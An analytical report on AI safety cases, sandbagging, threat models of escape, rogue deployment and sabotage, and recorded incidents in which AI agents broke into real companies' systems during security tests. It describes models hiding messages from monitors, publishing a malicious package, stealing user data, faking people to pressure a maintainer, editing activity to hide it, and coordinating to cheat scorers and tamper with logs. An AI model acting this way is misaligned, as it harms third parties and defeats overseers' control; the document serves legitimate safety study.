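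Balesni and colleagues warn that some abilities seem to appear abruptly. They suggest spacing tests by growth in general capability, measured for example by the computing power used in training, and testing intermediate models if a new model jumps too far ahead. This would help more than testing at fixed time intervals, provided the dangerous ability grows roughly in step with general capability.

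Setting the alert threshold also takes judgment. On a set of AI research tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions without triggering an alert. Google had set the threshold above human performance because it expected such short, self-contained tasks to be easy for AI. The system seems to have worked better for hacking, where a marked increase in ability led Google to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. Google's framework also lets the company move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level.

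Google requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. That could be late for misalignment, because the model may already have been working inside the company, though Google says it manages risk throughout development, on various versions of a model. Meanwhile, its engineers are trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence the safety case relies on, since a useful agent has to understand its surroundings, plan, and anticipate what people think. Barrett and colleagues say that capability growth during the period a claim covers is a challenge to a safety case, as are slow responses and code that has already shipped.

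A model can also gain abilities without further training, for example when someone connects it to a new tool, gives it memory between sessions, or writes a better scaffold. Google tries to allow for this by testing models with the scaffolding and computing power it expects people to use. But its routine checks for new capabilities happen after a training run ends, so they could miss an improvement that comes entirely from new software.

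### Tests that a model can fail on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, is the worst case for a capability threshold because the developer can test on schedule and still never see the ability. The threshold works only if tests detect a dangerous ability before the model becomes able and willing to hide it.

Balesni and colleagues consider three ways to argue that a model isn't sandbagging. A developer could show that the model is incapable of it, monitor the model for any intention to do it, or train the model in a way that prevents it.

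DeepMind's case would need to assume that the model can't sandbag, but that assumption is circular. Sandbagging takes strategic reasoning and some awareness of oversight, and evaluators can't assume that a model lacks these abilities while testing for them. A model could fail DeepMind's tests because it has no situational awareness or because it has plenty and chose to fail. The reviewers point out that DeepMind acknowledged the second possibility and did nothing to rule it out. That doesn't make sandbagging likely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google says often failed to reason through its situation or find a credible strategy, but it becomes harder to dismiss with each more capable successor.

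Monitoring works as long as the model's written reasoning reveals its intentions. A model might disguise its reasoning, for example by giving ordinary words a private meaning, or scheme without writing anything down. Balesni and colleagues thought that showing a monitor was reliable would be much harder if the model could disguise its reasoning, and impossible with the methods of 2024 if it could scheme silently. They hoped that researchers might eventually learn to detect such reasoning in the model's internal activity.

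To prevent sandbagging, a developer can train the model on excellent solutions to tasks very similar to the test. This should make it hard for the model to underperform deliberately on the test. The solutions have to be at least as good as the model's real best and suit the way it works. If a model is best at solving physics problems by simulation, training it on algebraic solutions could make it look less capable than it is. The method is less reliable for long tasks, because the model's own steps gradually lead it into situations unlike those in its training examples.

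A model that merely realizes it is being tested can also distort the results. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated auditor was set to red-teaming. Models sometimes correctly recognized a scenario as a test, which usually made them act more safely, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher. These tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, but like inability tests, they rely on the model behaving much the same when nobody is testing it.

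### What replaces the argument

The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* had exploratory thresholds for misalignment, with no explicit rules for accepting the risk. The April 2026 version adds a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". For a model below this and every other level, Google still relies on an inability argument, accepting the risk because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm.

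For models above this level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk from misalignment, taking into account the model's abilities, its tendencies and the company's defenses. It may add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning in high-risk internal work. It can also accept a model it considers very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought this sort of alignment argument was too immature to rely on, and the science would need to have advanced considerably since then to justify it.

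In DeepMind's 2025 case, severe harm required both abilities. In the 2026 framework, having both is only the point at which misalignment risks "may begin to arise", and Google requires a full safety case for these risks only at higher levels, which concern how far a model can speed up or automate AI research. A model could therefore have both abilities, which Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked according to the 2025 case, and still be deployed without a safety case about scheming. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the definition of the new level "notably vague" and objects that it's unclear which tests would show that a model has reached it. This matters a lot because the inability argument no longer applies once a model reaches that level.

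Google, at least, seems to be relying less on inability arguments and more on broader ones. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still compares the model with capability thresholds, but it also has sections on controlling AI systems, alignment, the overall risk of losing control, and deliberate underperformance in tests. A company that buys access to such a model may be worse off because, as Barrett and colleagues note, developers don't currently give customers model safety cases that they could build into their own.

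An inability argument is much more secure when the ability is missing because of the system's design. Balesni and colleagues give the trivial example of GPT-2, an early language model whose architecture and training data rule out processing audio. Nobody has to test for this ability, and GPT-2 couldn't be hiding it. Stealth and situational awareness have no obvious design barrier of this kind, because they draw on the same general reasoning that makes a model useful.

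## Escape, sabotage and slow harm: which AI threat models need an order

Inability arguments try to rule out many kinds of harm at once by showing that a model lacks something all of them require. But the harms that worry AI developers have quite different requirements. A model that copies itself to an outside computer has to complete several steps correctly and in order, while a model that quietly does mediocre safety research may only have to continue its assigned work.

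### Bostrom's takeover in four phases

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early staged model of AI catastrophe in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It has four phases:

1. Pre-criticality. Researchers build a "seed AI" that depends on them for most of its improvement.
2. Recursive self-improvement. The AI becomes better at AI design than its makers, improves itself rapidly, and gains other abilities such as hacking and persuasion.
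3. Covert preparation. The AI plans how to achieve its aims and hides them. If its makers have confined it, it may talk or hack its way out.
4. Overt implementation. The AI is now strong enough to do without secrecy, and acts openly.

This looks like a kill chain, but Hutchins and colleagues listed phases to show defenders how many chances they have, whereas Bostrom wanted to explain why people might get almost no warning. He called the danger a "treacherous turn". An AI with bad aims has good reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to win, and it can cooperate more convincingly as it gets smarter. His model has time order but assumes that visibility order will fail.

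The earlier phases are prerequisites mainly for the last one, since an AI that openly attacks people before it can beat them will probably lose. Self-improvement is less clearly a prerequisite, because developers can give the AI the abilities it needs through ordinary training, and they are trying to.

Developers can at least try to measure how much AI research their models are doing, and Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15, 2026, were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR had access to extensive non-public data for this review. If people can still disagree about whether a model has crossed an early warning threshold, they may also disagree about when Bostrom's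 second phase has begun.

### Agents running without permission

A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. To do lasting harm, it must start, stay hidden, and survive attempts to shut it down, so it is one of the more sequential AI threats.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses what harmful actions AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and explained how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

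The agents seem to have been especially bad at hiding. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, models often tried to keep secrets from AI monitors by writing in Base64, a common text encoding that the monitors could read just as easily.

A staged defense suits the threat of rogue deployment fairly well, because a deployment has to start before it can entrench itself, and in early 2026 agents were much closer to being able to start one than to entrench it. A rogue deployment also needs computing power for as long as it runs, whereas a thief may need a stolen password to work only once. A company that tracks what all its processors are doing therefore gets another chance to find the rogue agents every day.

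Warning before a rogue deployment starts is harder to get, because an agent whose job includes launching other agents could start one with a command that looks like all its other commands. The time between a deployment starting and becoming robust may also shrink. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the months after its assessment, which it tentatively planned to repeat in late 2026.

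The pilot had limits as an independent check. Any company could have left without public notice before approving the use of its private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and these arrangements seem more likely to have made the findings too mild than too alarming.

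The definition of a rogue deployment leaves out a large group of threats. It excludes an agent that skews the results of a safety experiment during an authorized session, because people know the agent is running and want it to. It also excludes an agent that gradually persuades managers to relax a rule. METR's finding about robustness is not very reassuring in these cases, because the company itself keeps the agent running.

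Self-exfiltration, the threat in the earlier example of a short safety case, takes more steps. The model must get its weights out of the company and have somewhere to run them. Every step is necessary, although an accomplice or a careless engineer could complete one for the model. If the network is the only way out, a strict limit on how much data can leave would stop the model from copying its weights out, whatever it had done beforehand.

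A late alarm helps much less against escape than against a rogue deployment. A company that finds unauthorized agents on its own servers can turn the servers off. Once the weights have left those servers, the company may have no way to stop the copy, so the alarm has to come before the transfer finishes.

### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's risk reports consider escape alongside quieter kinds of sabotage. The threat they describe is a model that uses its access inside a powerful organization to tamper with that organization's systems or decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) divides this into eight pathways:

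1. Diffuse sandbagging, meaning poor work spread thinly across safety research
2. Targeted undermining of particular safety research
3. Backdoors in code that future misaligned models could use
4. Poisoning of the data used to train future models
5. Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation
6. A persistent rogue deployment inside the company
7. Undermining of research at other leading AI developers
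8. Undermining of decisions within major governments

Only self-exfiltration and the rogue deployment look much like a break-in. In most of the other pathways, the developer has already given the model the access it needs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges that the model had the opportunity to perform most of the actions in the pathways. Anthropic could not rule out any pathway based on limited access alone.

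Attacks that use backdoors or poisoned data do depend on order, but different models carry out the steps. One model has to plant a backdoor before a later model can use it. Months might pass between the two steps, which makes them hard to connect. But the backdoor has to stay in the code until the later model uses it, which gives defenders time to search for it and perhaps find it.

When a model works inside another company or a government, the first signs of misbehavior may appear on computers that its developer can't see. Anthropic admitted in February that it knew less about exactly how its models were used outside the company. Its April update on Mythos Preview dropped the last two pathways because only a small group of outside customers had access to the model.

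The definition of the threat also narrowed that spring. In February it included innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations, but in April Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes". Excluding them is reasonable in a study of misalignment, but it removes one of the threats that a staged model handles worst, because an agent that breaks something important by accident needs no preparation and gives no warning.

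In a pilot version of these reports, Anthropic (2025) had already found that its evidence was most reassuring about pathways that need extended, reliable and undetected work. A long covert campaign gives a model many chances to make a mistake. The evidence was less reassuring about pathways that a model could complete quickly or with less care.

By August 2026 Anthropic was also claiming that the eight pathways in its threat modeling covered the risk well enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He calls the list useful but points out that Anthropic thought explicitly about how to handle each item on it. Success against those eight threats is therefore weak evidence about a ninth that nobody has thought of. It would be much better evidence if Anthropic had designed its defenses without seeing the list.

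### A product of three factors

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives its most formal argument that the risk is low. It covers the company's models as of July 15, 2026, and focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2.

Anthropic separates misalignment that it already has reason to believe exists from misalignment that it doesn't know about. It then divides the unknown part in two. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of situations, so training and testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is

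chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

The formula has no stages, so a model can't invalidate it by skipping or reordering stages. The only difficulty is estimating its factors. Mowshowitz calls it an "accounting identity", true but not obviously useful.

Most of the estimates depend on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. In tests, the models were poor at working through problems without writing out their reasoning and at leaving things out of the reasoning they wrote. They were also poor at disguising their actions and at misbehaving only on selected occasions.

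This is an inability argument, like DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Anthropic mainly uses it to establish visibility order. A model that can't hide could still do harm, but Anthropic claims it would see signs of the problem in time. That also requires someone to be looking in the right place.

If the claim is wrong, several of the factors will be wrong together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert abilities. If it lacks them, there is a 1% chance that it has a dangerous misalignment that tests missed, and safeguards would fail to prevent 10% of the harm. If it has them, those figures are 20% and 90%. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of 0.5% of the possible harm. Calculating the loss in each case and then averaging gives 1.9%, more than three times as much. About 95% of this larger figure comes from the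 unlikely case in which the model has strong covert abilities.

Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert abilities, and it lists this possibility first among the limitations of its argument. It also says that its claims together imply a very low risk, but it rates the risk as "low" to allow for uncertainty. Allowing this margin is sensible, though it's hard to know how wide it should be when the main worry is that the evidence is misleading.

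### Repeated attempts instead of stages

To argue that safeguards would prevent most of the harm, Anthropic relies on a chain of four claims:

1. A model that tries to cause such harm will probably try many times.
2. Many of those attempts will probably happen where Anthropic monitors.
3. Anthropic will probably notice at least one of them.
4. Once it notices one, it will probably stop the harm.

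These are links in an argument, not phases of an attack. The model doesn't have to scout first, and its attempts can come in any order, so the argument avoids many of the objections to the kill chain. The argument still depends on order in one respect, because Anthropic has to notice an attempt before the attempts add up to a catastrophe.

All four links also have to hold. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. The first link matters so much because, as the earlier calculation for repeated attempts showed, a model that succeeds early may never make the later attempts that would have exposed it.

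A model that waits for one excellent opportunity would break the first link. In April Anthropic accepted that, in principle, a misaligned model might decide that it must not get caught, and so do nothing or act only in ways that people would not notice for many months. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 would follow this strategy without "intermediate failures" that gave the company some warning. This argument also relies on visibility order, with the warning expected to come from clumsier behavior or clumsier models.

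That expectation is plausible while abilities improve gradually, because a model learning to deceive people should be bad at it for a while. But Anthropic also lists sudden changes in abilities and tendencies as a limitation. It considered the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview larger than those between earlier releases, so it gave less weight to its experience with earlier models.

Mowshowitz objects on different grounds, arguing that noticing an attempt may not be enough. Anthropic already detects some misbehavior and tolerates it, such as models working around obstacles to finish a task. A more dangerous kind of misalignment might produce similar behavior, and staff would then see it without recognizing the danger. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice in time. During tests, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and in three cases hacked real websites, and the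 company found out only through a later review.

Anthropic limits the four-link argument to reversible harm from internal use. This makes sense, because detecting one attempt out of many may be too late if another has already done permanent damage. For irreversible harm, Anthropic argues separately that the most likely routes are self-exfiltration and a persistent rogue deployment, and that it would probably prevent catastrophe in both cases. Mowshowitz isn't convinced that the company could reliably stop future self-exfiltration, and he rejects its argument that it could limit the harm afterward. For a highly capable model, he is probably right that the defense has failed once the model escapes.

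### Why sandbagging gets its own argument

Anthropic exempts diffuse sandbagging from the four-link argument as well, although the harm might be reversible and the model would presumably do it often.

Sandbagging gives a monitor little to recognize. A model that tries to steal a credential has to run a command, but a model that holds back may simply fail to suggest the best experiment, as researchers and well-behaved models often do. Seeing this repeatedly doesn't help the monitor much if no single instance looks wrong, and there may be no clear moment to step in.

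Anthropic also argues that sandbagging is less worrying because it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and the company has some chance of catching it. Suppose sandbagging cuts the pace of safety research by 20%, so that a year's work takes 15 months. Nobody comes to harm during the extra three months unless the company also deploys something whose danger the finished research would have revealed. The company could avoid that harm by waiting for the research to finish.

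The company is less likely to wait if it doesn't know it is behind. A misleading result could also persuade it to stop looking, which would do more damage than a delay. So the first reason seems fairly strong for a small reduction in effort, and weaker if the poor work affects the research the company uses to decide whether a model is safe.

On the second reason, Mowshowitz agrees that people would probably catch conscious sandbagging over time. He is more worried about sandbagging that comes from a lack of motivation, which he thinks clearly exists to some degree. An unmotivated model has no plan that people could uncover, and perhaps no deceptive reasoning that they could read. He doubts the effects are large enough to be a serious problem yet, but he thinks Anthropic's argument is overconfident.

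None of the three meanings of order helps much here. The only prerequisite is that the company gives the model safety research to do, and the company wants to keep doing that. The earlier arithmetic on small amounts of harm applies, because a defender would have to compare a large body of work with what the model could have produced.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic's own risk ratings have risen gradually. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the first rating as "very low but not negligible", and Anthropic repeated that rating in February 2026. In April the rating was still very low, but higher than for previous models, and in August it rose to low.

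METR (2026) accepted the February rating for Claude Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was confident partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The main disagreement, according to the review's summary, was that Opus 4.6 might recognize alignment tests and behave differently during them.

A few weeks of public use without apparent problems is useful evidence that a model doesn't misbehave often, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't misbehave in ways people would miss for months. Anthropic kept Model 2 for internal use, so there was no public use to learn from.

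Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in aligning the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect higher risk.

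They had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That weakens the claims that harmful attempts would reach monitored places and that somebody would notice them.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions during the publication process.

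The reasons for the rating matter, though agreement on it can obscure this. If good monitoring keeps the risk low, a more capable model is a problem only to the extent that it can evade the monitoring. If limited ability keeps the risk low, the rating is weak evidence about the successors of July's models, as is usual for inability arguments.

### Harm with no decisive step

Each threat so far has involved a model doing something its developer would object to if they knew about it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that could happen even if every AI system did roughly what its owner wanted.

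Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do most of this work better and more cheaply, competition will push organizations to use them, and each organization will have less reason to care what people want.

The effects can reinforce each other. Companies that rely on AI might use their wealth to influence regulation, and a government that gets most of its revenue from those companies might be slower to protect people's jobs. Voters could still object, but by then AI systems might produce most of the news and arguments voters see. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence in this way, without AI systems coordinating to seize power.

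AI must first be able to replace people in many important roles. But society can lose its influence in any order, and no single contract, layoff or law is the step that defenders should have blocked. Most of the evidence would be public, yet people could watch employment and tax revenue change for years and still disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe caused by an advanced AI system, such as the last phase of Bostrom's takeover. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms. In her example, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations slowly weaken society until it can't withstand another shock.

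Her account depends slightly more on order than gradual disempowerment does, because the weakening has to come before the shock that causes the collapse. But blocking one shock isn't enough when many others could do the same damage. The same was true of Bhopal, if Leveson is right that something else would have set off the accident anyway.

Anthropic's pathways deliberately leave out most of this slow loss of human influence, because the company counts only catastrophic harm that comes from a model's misaligned computations. Law firms that replace their junior lawyers with a well-behaved model don't count, however many do it. A developer could therefore be right that misalignment risk is low even if people are losing influence.

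### Whether slow harm leaves time to correct it

Slow harm does give defenders more time to respond. A sudden takeover might leave hours, while a decline over 20 years leaves time for research, elections, lawsuits and new laws. People have sometimes used such time well. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Researchers reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to limit the gases.

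Gradual disempowerment is also easier to study than scheming in one respect, because it can happen without anyone hiding it. Statisticians can measure wages, or how often officials overrule an AI system's advice, without worrying that an AI system is trying to deceive them. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop measures of human influence.

But the ozone case had a measurable quantity, a fairly clear cause, and substitutes that industry could adopt. Human influence is much harder to measure, its decline could have many causes, and the AI systems involved would be making money and doing useful work. Cause and effect may be as hard to separate as they were for the isolated user of an AI assistant.

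People's ability to correct the problem may also decline while the evidence accumulates. Suppose their influence over institutions falls by 10% a year, and it takes ten years for the evidence to convince most of them. By then they have about 35% of the influence they started with, and may no longer be able to force a change. Ten years of warning therefore helps less than it would if their influence stayed constant.

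Slow harm is probably easier to correct in its early years, when people still have most of their influence and can reverse decisions easily, but that is also when the evidence is weakest. The argument that slow harm leaves more time to respond is much stronger for a society that agrees in advance what it will measure and when it will act than for one that waits for an unmistakable sign.

### The verdicts

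The table lists the threats together. Where it shows that prerequisite order holds, blocking the prerequisite can work even if early warning fails, provided the defender can block it without giving up too much and nobody else supplies it.

| Threat | Prerequisite order | Time order | Visibility order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's takeover | Holds for the last phase, which needs enough power to win | Holds in his account, though developers may supply the abilities | Expected to fail, because the AI hides its aims |
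| Small rogue deployment | Holds, but ordinary work may supply the access | Little, since starting can take one command | Weak before the start, better afterward |
| Robust rogue deployment | Holds, and the need for computing power never ends | Holds, because starting comes before entrenching | Fairly good while models are bad at hiding |
| Self-exfiltration | Holds, because the weights have to leave | Holds | Useful only before the transfer finishes |
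| Backdoors and poisoned data | Holds across models | Holds, possibly with months between steps | Fails unless somebody finds what the earlier model planted |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Holds, but the job supplies the access | Little | Depends on somebody checking the results |
| Diffuse sandbagging | Needs only assigned work | None | Fails unless somebody compares a large body of work |
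| Undermining other developers or governments | Holds, because they have to use the model | Varies | Signs may appear where the developer can't see them |
| Gradual disempowerment | Needs AI that can replace people in many roles | No fixed order | Signs are public but ambiguous |
| Accumulative collapse | Needs a weakened society, but many shocks could finish it | Weakening comes before collapse | Possible, if people track the combined harm |

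## What recorded incidents show about order

By late 2026 there were real cases to compare with these verdicts, including several in which AI agents broke into outside computers. Unlike most reports of human intrusions, an agent's transcript lists every action in order. In most of these cases, people had given the agents, by design or by mistake, the access that an intruder normally has to gain. The agents also left many early signs, but usually nobody was reading them at the time.

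### Four break-ins during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into the systems of real organizations. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, security tests in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. A configuration mistake had in fact given them internet access. As is standard in these tests, the models ran without the released versions' safeguards against hacking.

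The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. About 30 actions into its session, it used login details from the exercise to reach the internet. By action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Publishing it took more than 1,300 further actions because the model needed an account. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and tried to find money to pay for one. After it published the package, 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

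Claude Opus 4.7 gave much less warning. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked its practice target unsuccessfully for about 1,800 actions, then found a real company with nearly the same name. About 25 actions later, it was downloading the company's user data. Three other runs of the test attacked the same company.

The other two cases began when the practice target became unavailable. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It looked for a replacement, decided the real internet was a replica, and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped after recognizing a real company's name. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, but a second configuration mistake disabled the command for doing so. The model tried to give up seven more times during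 the session. It also broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information.

The test environments already had internet access, so a defender watching for an agent to force its way out would have had no warning. All four break-ins still depended on that access. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated, so blocking internet access would have worked even without early warning.

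### Finding them months later

Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models on July 21, 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review started on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations before publishing its report, and neither had noticed anything.

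The review relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and the January case was in it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, first filtering for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then having Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

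The result is fairly reassuring about break-ins over the internet. It is much less informative about other misbehavior, because about 98% of the transcripts never reached the second pass. Those could easily include a transcript of a model skewing an experiment without going online.

Someone watching live would have had more than 1,300 actions in which to step in during the Mythos 5 case, but only a couple of dozen in the Opus 4.7 case. Visibility order failed in both because nobody saw the signs in the log until after the harm. Nobody had set up an alarm that would stop either run, unlike at Target, where alarms went off and staff ignored them.

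### Reckless, with no sign of a longer plan

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It now attributes the behavior to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify continuing. It found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

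The evidence of biased reasoning is strong for Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so only about 1% of the time. Anthropic also replayed the session from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model said so in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route.

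Asking the model what it was doing would have worked best early on and worst at the last step. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in as many as 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package.

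Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question described its reply as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect, but it suggests that the model's answers depended partly on who might read them, which slightly qualifies the finding of no concealment.

These cases also raise a problem for inability arguments based on situational awareness. DeepMind's 2025 case assumed that a misaligned model needs such awareness to cause severe harm. The damage here was far from catastrophic, but some of it happened because models misjudged where they were, or at least reasoned as if they had. A low score on a test of situational awareness would therefore have been weak evidence that they wouldn't harm real companies.

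Recklessness seems easier to correct than a long-term plan. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's session with an explicit option to end a failed task without penalty, the model ended the task every time within four turns of losing its target. Opus 4.7 knew its target was real but assumed it had permission. It accessed the company's site in about 69% of unmodified replays, in 23% after a notice forbidding access, and in none after a more forceful note from the operator. A scheming model might also stop when told to, but it would have a reason to try again later.

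A reckless model that stops may start again. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The internal model's decision to stop was also partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the session from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

### An alert that came in time, and one that came late

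*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a model working on a security test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, though AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

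The attempt itself exposed the model, so the defenders didn't need to detect its preparation. They also couldn't have relied on the model to warn them. In AISI's wider analysis of cheating, models' reasoning often didn't mention the prohibited action, and when asked about it afterward, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

A more serious case followed in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a security challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately allowed and the developers' hacking filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

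One Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic's finding of no concealment therefore applies only to its own four incidents, not everything Mythos 5 did that summer.

The activity began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, well after the first attempts to cause serious harm but before any such harm occurred. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The maintainer had refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

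The July case also included a strategy spread over several instances. One agent left public messages that offered to work with others on the challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used those accounts, which let each of them skip a step.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. According to Greenblatt's summary, there were about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox. Within four hours they had developed a general way of cheating on their test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

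Unlike the Claude models in Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's models had to break out of their test environment, and they did so through a previously unknown software flaw. The breakout looks like a conventional staged intrusion. But an agent could use a method it had read about on the message board without working it out itself, so a monitor that read each sandbox separately could have missed how the agents' work was connected.

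The table compares the incidents for which both the missing steps and the discovery are reasonably clear.

| Incident | What people or mistakes supplied | First clear sign | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Internet access, and login details inside the exercise | More than 1,300 actions before publication | Anthropic's review in July |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company | Internet access, and a practice target with nearly the same name | About 25 actions before it took user data | The same review |
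| Internal model attacks a neighboring system | Internet access, and a target that shut down | A long debate over whether the internet was real | The same review |
| Early Opus 4.6 enters a third party's machine | Internet access, and a broken command for quitting | Its first attempt to give up | A chance find in August, about seven months later |
| A model tries to reach AISI's test infrastructure | An impossible task | The attempt itself | A security alert |
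| Agents target an open-source project | Deliberate internet access, and accounts left by an earlier agent | Up to three days before the alert | Unusual traffic, and a wary maintainer |

### Larger collections, and what gets into them

Six incidents are too few to establish a pattern. METR's larger collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehavior. METR rates each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Both ratings depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent.

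Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

That conclusion is less reassuring because a case with successfully erased logs is less likely to enter the collection. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, picking the most interesting from a quick review of cheating incidents. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's large share may mean only that it publishes more. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or didn't report.

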